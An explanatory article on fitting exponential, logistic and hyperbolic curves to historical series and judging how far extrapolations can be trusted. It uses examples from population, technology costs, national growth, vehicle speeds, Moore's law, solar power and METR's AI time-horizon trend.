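# Extrapolating exponential trends and fitting curves to long historical series

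## What are exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth, and how is a curve fitted to a historical series?

Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past data beyond the last observation. Forecasters of population, economic output and technology do this in two main ways. One is to assume that a recent growth rate will continue, for instance that a quantity that grew by 2% a year over the past decade will keep growing at that rate. The other is to fit a mathematical curve to a long historical series, covering centuries or even billions of years, and use the formula to calculate future values. Some of these formulas become infinite at a finite date, and a few forecasters have offered that date as their prediction.

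Extrapolation and curve fitting both assume a shape of growth, and most of the literature uses one of three. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes how all three have been used to study human population. Thomas Malthus assumed a constant growth rate. Pierre François Verhulst argued in the 1830s that limited resources must slow and eventually stop growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and gave 13 November 2026 as the date when the curve becomes infinite.

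### The three curves and their growth rates

The growth rate of a quantity N is its increase per unit of time divided by N itself. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematics of Predicting Growth*, classifies curves by how this rate depends on the size the quantity has already reached. The simplest dependence is a straight line,

growth rate = a + bN,

and all three curves are cases of it.

If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. The quantity then follows N(t) = N₀e^(gt), where N₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. The doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, equals 0.693/g. At 2% a year, it is about 35 years and stays the same as long as growth remains exponential.

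If b is negative, the growth rate falls as N grows and reaches zero at a ceiling L, which produces the logistic curve, or S-curve. The growth rate is r(1 − N/L), where r is the rate when N is very small. The curve grows at 0.9r when N is 10% of L and at 0.5r when N is half of L. Its formula is N(t) = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date at which N passes L/2. That date is also the inflection point, after which the yearly increase shrinks instead of growing. Ecologists call L the carrying capacity. Nielsen objects to this name when L comes only from a fitted line, because the real limit may be different and growth may collapse before N reaches the calculated one.

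If a is zero and b is positive, the growth rate is proportional to size. The solution is the hyperbola

N(t) = K/(t* − t),

where K is a constant and t* is the singularity date, at which the denominator reaches zero. The growth rate works out at 1/(t* − t). So a hyperbola grows at 1% a year when it is 100 years from t*, at 2% when it is 50 years away and at 10% when it is ten years away. It doubles in half the time left. With 64 years to go the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, then 4, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into the 64 years. (At today's rate held fixed the first doubling would take 44 years; it comes sooner because the rate rises on the way.) The singularity date is a property of the formula. Nobody observes it, and Yakovenko notes that beyond it the formula gives a negative population.

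Superexponential growth is a broader category than hyperbolic growth and includes any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that if the growth rate of a quantity N is proportional to N^δ, any positive δ produces a singularity at a finite date t*. Near t*, N follows (t* − t)^(−1/δ), which is the plain hyperbola when δ = 1. Not all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. Nielsen works through a growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each year regardless of size, and the resulting curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every date.

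### Why every smooth curve is exponential for a while

The logarithm of an exponential curve rises by the same amount every year, so it plots as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. For any other smooth rising curve, the slope of the logarithm is still the growth rate at each moment, but it changes over time. Over a short window the slope changes little, so the logarithm is nearly straight and the curve is locally exponential, meaning close to exponential within that window, whatever its longer shape.

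How short the window must be follows from a standard approximation. If a quantity grows at rate g today, and g itself changes by g′ per year, then h years from now

ln N(t + h) ≈ ln N(t) + gh + ½g′h².

Curves with the same size and growth rate today have the same first two terms on the right-hand side. They differ only in the g′ term, which grows with the square of the time elapsed. The value of g′ is zero for an exponential, g² for a hyperbola, and −g²x/(1 − x) for a logistic that has reached a fraction x of its ceiling.

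Suppose three quantities all equal 1 today and are all growing today at one sixtieth, or 1.67%, a year. The first follows a hyperbola and is 60 years from its singularity date. The second follows a logistic curve and is at 20% of its ceiling, which is therefore 5. The third grows exponentially.

| Years from today | Hyperbola | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
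| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.95 |
| 60 | infinite | 2.33 | 2.72 |

After five years the three curves agree to two decimal places. After 20 years the logistic is within 2% of the exponential, and the hyperbola is about 7% above it. The large differences come in the next 40 years, when the hyperbola's growth rate rises from 2.5% to 5% and then without limit, while the logistic's falls to 1.1%. At year 60 the logistic is at only 47% of its ceiling and has not reached its inflection point, so its yearly additions are still growing. A forecaster has to work from the row for 20 years ago, where the values differ by at most about 0.04.

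An exponential with a constant growth rate can also fit data whose actual growth rate varied a lot, because the size of a quantity depends on the sum of its past growth rates, in which the ups and downs largely cancel. Nielsen gives the example of Sweden, where the rate of natural increase (births minus deaths) did not fluctuate around any constant value, yet an exponential with a constant rate reproduces the population data reasonably well. The curve clearly disagrees with the data only at the end of the series, where the actual rate is far from the assumed one. This is a problem for forecasting, because a forecast starts from the end of the series.

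A single doubling time therefore fully describes only exponential growth. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years (2015)* notes, for population, that describing any other curve requires stating how the doubling time changes with time or size. A report that a quantity "doubles every ten years" applies to the period covered by the data, and extending it beyond that period requires a further assumption.

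### Linear, semi-log and log-log plots

On a plot with linear scales on both axes, exponentials and hyperbolas both look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, and a logistic looks like a stretched S. The early values of a hyperbola grow steadily but slowly, so what looks like centuries of stagnation followed by a sudden take-off may be one unbroken curve.

A semi-log plot shows time on an ordinary scale and the quantity on a logarithmic one, so equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. An exponential curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve starts out almost straight, then bends towards the horizontal. A hyperbolic curve bends upwards. Johansen and Sornette use this upward bend as their evidence that world population grew faster than exponentially from year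 0 to 1970.

A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, and a power law appears on it as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. A logarithmic time axis needs a date to count from, and the choice of date can change the shape of the curve. To test for a hyperbola, one plots N against t* − t, the time remaining before the singularity. A hyperbola doubles each time that interval halves, so it appears as a straight line. An exponential on the same axes flattens out as t* approaches. At 1.67% a year, it grows by about 70% between 64 and 32 years before t*, but by less than 2% between two years and one year before, although both periods take up the same width on the axis.

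The drawback is that one must pick t* before drawing the plot. Plotting 1/N against ordinary time avoids this. For a hyperbola, 1/N equals (t* − t)/K, which is a straight line, and one can read off the singularity date t* where the line meets the time axis. Yakovenko recommends this plot for population and notes that physicists routinely use it for quantities that diverge at a phase transition.

### Least squares, R-squared and standard errors

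Once a plot has suggested a type of curve, fitting estimates its parameters, usually by least squares. Minitab's *Regression Analysis* (2013) defines a residual as the observed value minus the fitted value, and least squares chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The result depends on whether the residuals are calculated from raw values or from logarithms. With raw values, a 10% miss on an observation of 1,000 adds 10,000 to the sum, while a 10% miss on an observation of 10 adds only 1, so the largest observations, which in a growing series are the latest, largely determine the fit. With logarithms, equal percentage misses count equally. The usual way to fit an exponential is to take logarithms of the observations and fit a straight line to them.

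For example, MathWorks' *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* lists the United States census count for every tenth year from 1900, when it was 76.0 million, to 2020, when it was 331.4 million. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the ten counts from 1900 to 1990 gives exponential growth of 1.31% a year.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations from the average. For the census line, on the logarithmic scale, R-squared is 0.994, in large part because the population more than tripled over the period. When data rise that much, almost any rising curve fits them better than a flat line at their average. The same effect raises R-squared for long historical series that span several orders of magnitude. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*,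 which works through lecture notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, shows the effect with simulated data. For a straight line with a fixed amount of random error, R-squared is 0.94 when the data run from 1 to 10 on the horizontal axis, but 0.15 when they run only from 1 to 2.

In an example on the same page, a straight line fitted to data that follow a parabola still has an R-squared of 0.85. According to the page, R-squared values for raw data also can't be compared with those for logarithms of the data, which rules out a common way of choosing between curves.

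A more flexible formula can always raise R-squared. A polynomial of degree 12 can pass through all of 13 census counts, for an R-squared of exactly 1. Extended by one census, to 2030, that polynomial gives the United States a population of about 4.8 billion. MathWorks concludes that R-squared does not support extrapolation, and Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, includes not using it at all among his principles for testing forecasts.

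A standard error estimates how far a fitted number would typically move if the same process produced the data again with new random errors. The uncertainty is commonly given as a range of about two standard errors on either side of the number. The census growth rate of 1.31% has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Projected to 2020, the fitted line gives 382 million people, with a 95% range of roughly 347 to 421 million.

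Standard errors get much larger when two parameters of a curve can compensate for each other, as a singularity date and an exponent can. Johansen and Sornette found that when they let a least-squares fit choose both, many combinations did almost equally well, with typical errors only a few percent apart. So they fixed the date instead and tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that their exponents for population were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, so a steeper curve compensated for a later date. When they fitted the date as well, using a slightly extended formula, they got 2078 and an exponent of 1.9.

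### Hold-out tests

A standard error assumes that the chosen curve has the right shape. For an exponential fit, it accounts for scatter around the curve but not for the possibility that the growth isn't exponential. A hold-out test partly checks for that possibility by fitting the curve to only the earlier data and scoring it on the later data. According to the forecasting text *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, the held-out portion is usually about 20% of the sample and should ideally cover at least as long a period as the longest forecast required.

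The census line above was fitted to the counts for 1900–1990, so the counts for 2000, 2010 and 2020 can test it. The line overshoots them by 5%, 9% and 15%, and the 2020 count of 331.4 million falls below the 95% range. The errors are all in the same direction and grow as the line is extended, as one would expect from a wrong growth rate rather than from random errors. American population growth had slowed, and the 1990 count was already about 3% below the line, but the R-squared of 0.994 did not show this.

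The length requirement is difficult to meet for long-range forecasts. Someone forecasting 60 years ahead must hold back 60 years of data and fit the curve to what remains. This may be impossible for a series that is only a few years old.

### The same curves in forecasts of AI

These questions matter for AI forecasting because one of the field's most influential measures of progress is a near-straight line on a semi-log plot. METR, a research non-profit, measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It extended the trend to tasks of one working month (167 hours) and gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when models would reach that horizon.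 Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the models' release dates are not used to estimate their horizons. The exponential is therefore a pattern found in the results, without a theory of AI progress to explain it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and argue that the data alone cannot distinguish continued exponential growth from a plateau. Month-long tasks would come later than the straight line implies, or never, if the horizon is following a logistic curve, and sooner if it is following a hyperbola. METR's interval allows for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not for a future change in the trend, which METR counts among the main sources of uncertainty in its forecast.

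## How far ahead can a recent growth rate be trusted?

METR's forecast for month-long AI tasks extrapolates a growth rate from about six years of data. Forecasts like this can go wrong in three ways. Noise in the data may have distorted the estimated rate. The true rate may change after the last observation. People also tend to notice and extrapolate quantities that have just grown fast, and some of these grew fast partly by luck.

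A forecaster can calculate the error from noise with a short formula, but has to judge the effects of changing rates and of selection from how earlier extrapolations turned out. Researchers have checked many such extrapolations for technology costs, national economies and business data.

### The error from noise

Suppose the logarithm of a quantity rises by a fixed amount g every year, plus a random shock with standard deviation s. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock is permanent, so after a bad year growth resumes from the lower level. A least-squares line through the logarithms, like the one for the United States census, rests instead on the assumption that the quantity returns to the line after every departure.

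A forecaster can estimate g by averaging the last m yearly changes. To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times this average to the latest value. Two errors then build up. The coming years will bring h new shocks, whose variances add up to s²h. The estimated rate is also wrong by some amount, with variance s²/m, and multiplying the rate by h multiplies this variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

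forecast variance = s²(h + h²/m).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive this formula and test it on real technologies. For example, suppose m = 6 and s = 0.2, which means that growth in a typical year misses the trend by about 20%. Six years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (6 + 6) = 0.48, and the standard deviation is 0.69 in logarithms, or a factor of 2. The outcome has about a one-in-three chance of being more than double the forecast or less than half of it. Twelve years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (12 + 24) = 1.44, and the standard deviation is a factor of 3.3.

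The table gives the one-standard-deviation error, as a factor, for this level of noise and for different amounts of past data.

| Years ahead | Rate known exactly | 24 past yearly changes | 6 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The two parts of the variance are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (h = m). For longer forecasts, the error in the estimated rate is the larger part. More past data reduce only this part. Even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly would typically be off by a factor of 2 at 12 years.

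These factors apply to a forecast that may already be large. If the quantity's natural logarithm has been rising by 0.3 a year (35% annual growth), the 12-year forecast is 37-fold growth, with a one-standard-deviation range from 11-fold to about 120-fold.

The formula assumes that g never changes, that the forecaster knows s, and that the shocks are independent, normally distributed and of constant size. A forecaster who estimates s from the same six changes has to allow for more error. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 in the example. The typical errors then become factors of 2.4 at six years and 4.7 at twelve.

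A further assumption is that the forecaster did not choose the series because of its recent growth. Suppose 100 quantities all have a true growth rate of 0.1 a year and yearly noise of 0.2. Over six years, their average rates will differ by luck alone, and the fastest will typically show about 0.3. A forecaster who picks that one and extrapolates its rate for 12 years will predict 37-fold growth, whereas the typical outcome is 3.3-fold.

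### Forecasting technology costs in hindsight

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting, a hold-out test repeated from many starting dates. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household appliances and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Their average declines ranged from about 1% a year for carbon black, a filler used in tyres, to 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

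Their forecasting rule was a generalised Moore's law, which assumes that each technology's cost falls at its own constant percentage rate. For every possible starting year, they estimated that rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. To pool the errors for technologies as different as milk and memory chips, they divided each error by how much that technology's yearly changes had recently varied.

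The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to go the same way in successive years, contrary to the assumption that each year's shock is independent. Doubling the variance in the example above raises the typical error to a factor of 2.7 at six years and 5.5 at twelve.

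They also checked how much past data to use. Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 years, which suggests that the underlying growth rates were fairly stable. If the rates had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons of up to 11 years, they found no significant bias. Further ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

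The selection of technologies makes these results look somewhat better than a real forecaster's would. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 by looking at each whole series, including the years to be hindcast. A forecaster at the time could not have seen those years, and selecting this way tends to remove technologies whose progress stalled or reversed. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, is one of the 13 they left out. The hindcasts are therefore stronger evidence on how errors grow with the forecast horizon than on how often a falling cost stops falling.

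Costs that fell faster also fell less steadily. Across the 53 technologies, yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of decline, both in logarithms. A cost falling by 0.1 a year would have noise of about 0.1, and one falling by 0.5 a year would have noise of about 0.4. Forecast errors therefore tend to be widest for the fastest-improving technologies, which attract the most attention.

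*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies with at least ten years of cost and production data. Under Moore's law, cost depends on the date. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production. The other three rules were a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag and two combinations of the basic rules. For each starting date, the researchers fitted every rule to all the earlier data and scored its forecasts of later costs.

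Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was a close second, slightly worse at long horizons. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that it was dropped from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the remaining rules.

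Wright's law had an advantage here because its hindcasts used the actual later production, which a forecaster would have to predict. The two laws also overlap. If cumulative production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, cost is automatically a power law of cumulative production, and Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Both tend to miss when a trend breaks, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

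Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges correspond to errors of about a factor of 2 after 11 years and a factor of 5 after 21.

### National growth rates

The growth rates of countries persist much less than those of technologies. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) calculated the growth of output per person by decade for up to 142 countries, then correlated growth in one decade with growth in later ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a country's growth in one decade predicted its growth in the later one exactly, and 0 would mean that it was no help.

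| Growth in the | Correlation with the next decade | Two decades on | Three decades on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 0.08 | – |
| 1960s | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1970s | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| 1980s | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| 1990s | 0.24 | – | – |

Squaring these correlations shows that growth in one decade accounts for only 6% to 13% of the variation in growth in the next. Averaging over 20 years instead of ten raises the correlations only modestly, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

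For forecasting, Pritchett and Summers emphasize the regression coefficient, which was about 0.3, whereas simple extrapolation assumes a coefficient of 1. If a country has grown five percentage points faster than average, the best guess is that it will grow about one and a half points faster than average over the next decade. This tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones is called regression to the mean.

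China's output per person grew by 9.7% a year between 2000 and 2010. An Australian government paper projected growth of 7% a year for China and 6.75% for India until 2025, according to East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or asiaphobia* (2014). Pritchett and Summers calculated that China's economy would grow from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033 if its recent rate continued. Their regressions, which also allowed for China's level of income, gave $20 trillion to $21 trillion. For China and India together, the results of extrapolation and regression to the mean differed by $42 trillion.

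Professional forecasters expected some slowing, but less than past experience suggested. The coefficient on past growth was 0.48 in the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–2018, compared with an actual coefficient of 0.26 over comparable earlier periods.

Pritchett and Summers considered several reasons why China might be an exception, including its rapid growth and its size. Rapid growth did last longer than slow growth, with a persistence coefficient of 0.44 for countries above the average and 0.07 for those below it, but even 0.44 is well below 1. When they excluded China and India, growth was slightly less persistent in larger countries than in smaller ones.

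Extrapolation sometimes works very well for a country. Pritchett and Summers took Denmark's growth rate from 1890 to 1916, 1.9% a year, extended it for 94 years, and came within about 1% of actual output per person in 2010. They explain that Denmark was already growing at close to the world average of about 2%, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast. There is also some selection, since the rich countries known for steady growth are rich because their growth continued. Argentina is not among them, though its output per person in 1890 was about the same as that of France or Germany.

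Technologies and countries differ in how much the long-run rates vary from one case to another. Suppose a forecaster knows the average growth rate of a group of similar series, and that the true rates vary around it with variance v. If each true rate is constant, the best estimate for one series is

average + k × (recent rate − average), where k = v/(v + s²/m).

With s = 0.2 and m = 6, s²/m is about 0.0067. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, k is 0.86 and the recent rate should get most of the weight. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, k is 0.27 and most of the gap between an unusual recent rate and the average is probably noise. In the earlier example of 100 quantities with identical true rates, k is zero. Technologies improve at rates from 1% to more than 50% a year, so a technology's own record is informative. National growth rates have a standard deviation of about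 two percentage points, and they also change a lot within each country, which lowers k further.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters often have to predict thousands of series, such as the sales of every product in a warehouse, without studying each one. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) noted that most methods extend any trend at full strength throughout the forecast, although tests suggested that it would be better to weaken or ignore trends unlikely to persist. They proposed a damped trend, in which the predicted growth shrinks by a constant fraction at each step.

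On a logarithmic scale, an undamped forecast adds g × h to the latest value. A damped forecast adds

g × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h),

where φ is the damping parameter, usually between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and with φ = 0 the forecast is no change at all. With φ = 0.9, twelve years of forecast growth add up to about six and a half years at the current rate, and the total never exceeds nine years' worth. A quantity growing by 0.3 a year would then grow 7-fold in 12 years instead of 37-fold.

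Much of the evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. Each contest tests forecasts against held-out data from many series, mostly from business and economics. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, McKenzie and Gardner report that the damped trend had performed well in many studies over twenty years. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* concludes that it is still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. Gardner helped to develop the method, so these assessments are not independent, but *Why the damped trend works* cites the same conclusion from another forecasting researcher, Robert Fildes.

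The method's success does not mean that every trend fades, because it does well on average partly by adapting φ to the data. In the series of the M3 competition, held in 2000, the fitting procedure chose a damped trend only about 43% of the time. In the other cases it chose a simpler rule, ranging from no trend to a trend that continues at full strength.

The competitions are also a limited guide to long-range forecasting. M3's forecasts for yearly data extended only six years ahead. Over similar horizons, Farmer and Lafond found no general slowing in the decline of technology costs, so heavy damping would have made those forecasts worse. Forecasts based on national growth rates need much stronger damping. A forecaster can use hindcasts of similar series to decide how much to apply.

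### Vehicle speeds

In 1953 the United States Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time. The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine described the curve in a 1961 essay, reposted online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011). The curve began with people walking at 4 miles an hour and running at 10, then added horses at 30, ships at up to 40 and trains, which rose from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aircraft started at 30 in 1903 and passed the speed of sound in 1947. Each kind of vehicle approached a practical limit, but a faster kind replaced it, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

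According to Stine, Air Force officers used the curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. More cautious forecasts were less accurate. Stine recalled that he and other science-fiction writers had extended a constant exponential trend and expected space flight around 1975 and a Moon landing around the end of the century. The introduction to his essay mentions a planetarium director who, shortly after Sputnik, still expected a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000. Astronauts landed there in 1969.

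Stine then extended the same curve further. It still bent upwards on a semi-log plot, so speed was growing faster than exponentially, and he calculated that vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He wrote that all trend curves would become infinite before 2000, including life expectancy, so people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident. Another curve implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

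None of these predictions came true. Technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, reproduces a later chart of top vehicle speeds that rises steadily for about two centuries and then levels off. Stine did not change his mind. When the writer Damien Broderick asked him about the failed predictions, he answered, "Science Fiction is STILL too conservative" (Broderick 1996, in the mailing-list message *Re: PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*).

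The forecast for 1957 extended four years ahead, and the one for 1982 extended 21 years ahead from 1961. The early success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Stine told the story after Sputnik had made the curve famous. A forecast made with equal confidence that had missed would have been less likely to appear in his essay.

### Transistors and solar panels

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published his extrapolation for computer chips in 1965. The number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. According to The Space Review, he expected this rate to continue over the short term but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

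Some of the industry's leading experts expected much less. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kelly quotes Moore's memories of a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives asked about the next ten years. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast annual production of 750 million logic gates, which Moore thought perceptive but very high. Haggerty's forecast turned out to be far too low. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a silicon wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous, but the industry achieved it.

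Moore's law lasted for decades, but the rate changed. In 1965, Moore reported that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Farmer and Lafond give the familiar version of the law as a doubling every two years. Over ten years, the faster rate produces about 1,000-fold growth and the slower rate 32-fold. Over 40 years, they produce about a trillionfold and a millionfold. Someone who had extended the 1965 rate for 40 years would have correctly predicted roughly exponential growth but overestimated the number of components by a factor of about a million.

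Part of the regularity came from the industry's own planning. The Semiconductor Industry Association published a road map of the improvements companies had to make and when, and Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Kelly objects that such trends often begin before anyone knows about them. The density of magnetic storage, for instance, had been growing exponentially since 1956, long before anyone formulated a law for it. He also objects that solar panels and batteries did not improve exponentially, although investors wanted them to. But in Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of solar panels did fall exponentially, by about 10% a year, compared with about 40% for transistors.

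A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. The decline was uneven. Material shortages and other factors had pushed costs up for several years before Nagy and colleagues made their forecast, but they still projected the long-run trend. With data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond found an average decline of 10% a year and made a forecast consistent with the earlier one. At that rate, the price in 2030 would be about 15 cents a watt in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 level.

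They also extrapolated the amount of solar energy in use, with less confidence. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year over three decades, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both rates continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The International Energy Agency's most optimistic scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. The agency had recently raised that figure from 11%, which moved it closer to the trend. But the trend could not have continued for long, because five years after reaching 20%, solar would have exceeded all the energy the world used.

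### What a forecaster could have checked beforehand

Stine's forecast for 1982 had two weaknesses that were visible in 1961. It assumed that the growth rate would keep rising indefinitely, whereas Moore and the solar forecasters assumed only that the current rate would continue. It also ignored the speed of light, which physicists had accepted as a limit for half a century. Chips were not close to any such obvious limit. In 1967 the engineer Carver Mead worked through the physics of smaller transistors and found that shrinking them made chips faster and more efficient as well as cheaper, so manufacturers had a strong reason to keep shrinking them.

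A forecaster could not have told the two cases apart by the amount of data. Moore had only a few years of data in 1965, and under the error formula, a record that short supports only wide ranges for a forecast a decade ahead. A forecaster could reasonably have preferred Moore's extrapolation to Stine's without grounds to expect it to last 50 years.

Nuclear power shows the value of looking at more than one series. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast from 1980, based only on the growth of nuclear output, would have been far more optimistic than a later one. On output alone, nuclear power in 1980 could have looked as promising as solar power did in 2013. But solar panels became steadily cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three over the decades in their data. Expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of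 three for several decades, so assuming that the next plant would cost as much as the last one would probably have been more accurate.

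## Can an exponential be told from the early part of an S-curve?

World nuclear output was still growing fast in 1980 and later levelled off, so forecasters then were looking at the lower part of an S-curve. Whether a forecaster can see this from the data alone depends on how much of the curve has already happened and how noisy the observations are.

### When the ceiling becomes visible

Long before its midpoint m, the logistic N(t) = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = L·e^(r(t − m)). Dividing one by the other gives

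N/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − N/L.

The logistic therefore falls below its starting exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is half as high as the exponential. The statistician Udny Yule wrote in a 1925 address that the early growth "can hardly be distinguished from growth in geometric progression". Shulman (1997), *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints part of the address.

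If each observation has a typical error of 10%, a shortfall of 5% is hard to distinguish from noise. The shortfall reaches 10% only at a tenth of the ceiling, and measuring it requires knowing the starting exponential. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same observations, and a slightly lower rate hides most of the bend. The table shows how much of the bend is hidden for eleven evenly spaced observations that begin at 1% of the ceiling.

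| Share of ceiling reached | Latest value below starting exponential | Latest value below best-fitting exponential | Size of the bend, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 7% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 3.1 |

The last column compares the bend across all eleven observations with what 10% noise could produce by chance. Statisticians usually want a value of about 2 before they take a pattern seriously. When the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling, reaching 2 would take about 700 observations with independent errors. With eleven, the forecaster has to wait until the quantity is somewhere between a quarter and a half of its ceiling. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half takes a little more than three of the original doubling times.

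Growth rates offer a more direct check, because a logistic's percentage growth rate falls from the start. Yule pointed out that a population whose percentage growth rate rises steadily cannot be following a simple logistic. But growth rates are noisier than levels. If two successive observations each have a 10% error, the growth rate between them has an error of about 14 percentage points.

### Why the fitted ceiling is so uncertain

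Solving the logistic's growth rate, g = r(1 − N/L), for the ceiling gives

L = N/(1 − g/r).

Suppose a quantity started out growing at 10% a year, has reached 10 units and now grows at 9%. If it follows a logistic curve, its ceiling is 100. If the current rate is really 9.5%, the ceiling is 200, and if it is 8.5%, the ceiling is 67. At 10% there is no ceiling. The same half-point error matters much less later. When the quantity has reached 50 units and grows at 5%, the error moves the ceiling only to 111 or 91.

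Early data fix the starting rate r well, because every observation helps to determine it. Information about the ceiling comes almost entirely from the slowdown, which shows mainly in the last few points. For the same eleven observations with 10% errors, the standard least-squares approximation gives these typical (one-standard-error) uncertainties:

| Share of ceiling reached | Starting growth rate | Ceiling |
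|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | a factor of 2.3 |
| 50% | 5% | a factor of 1.3 |
| 75% | 4% | a factor of 1.15 |

At a tenth of the ceiling the approximation breaks down, and the data set no useful upper limit.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis studied these errors by simulation. They generated data from known S-curves, added random errors, and fitted logistics to see how well the fits recovered the original curves. They varied the size of the errors and the portion of the curve that the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) describes about 35,000 such fits. The resulting rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the true ceiling will be within 20% of the fitted value nine times out of ten.

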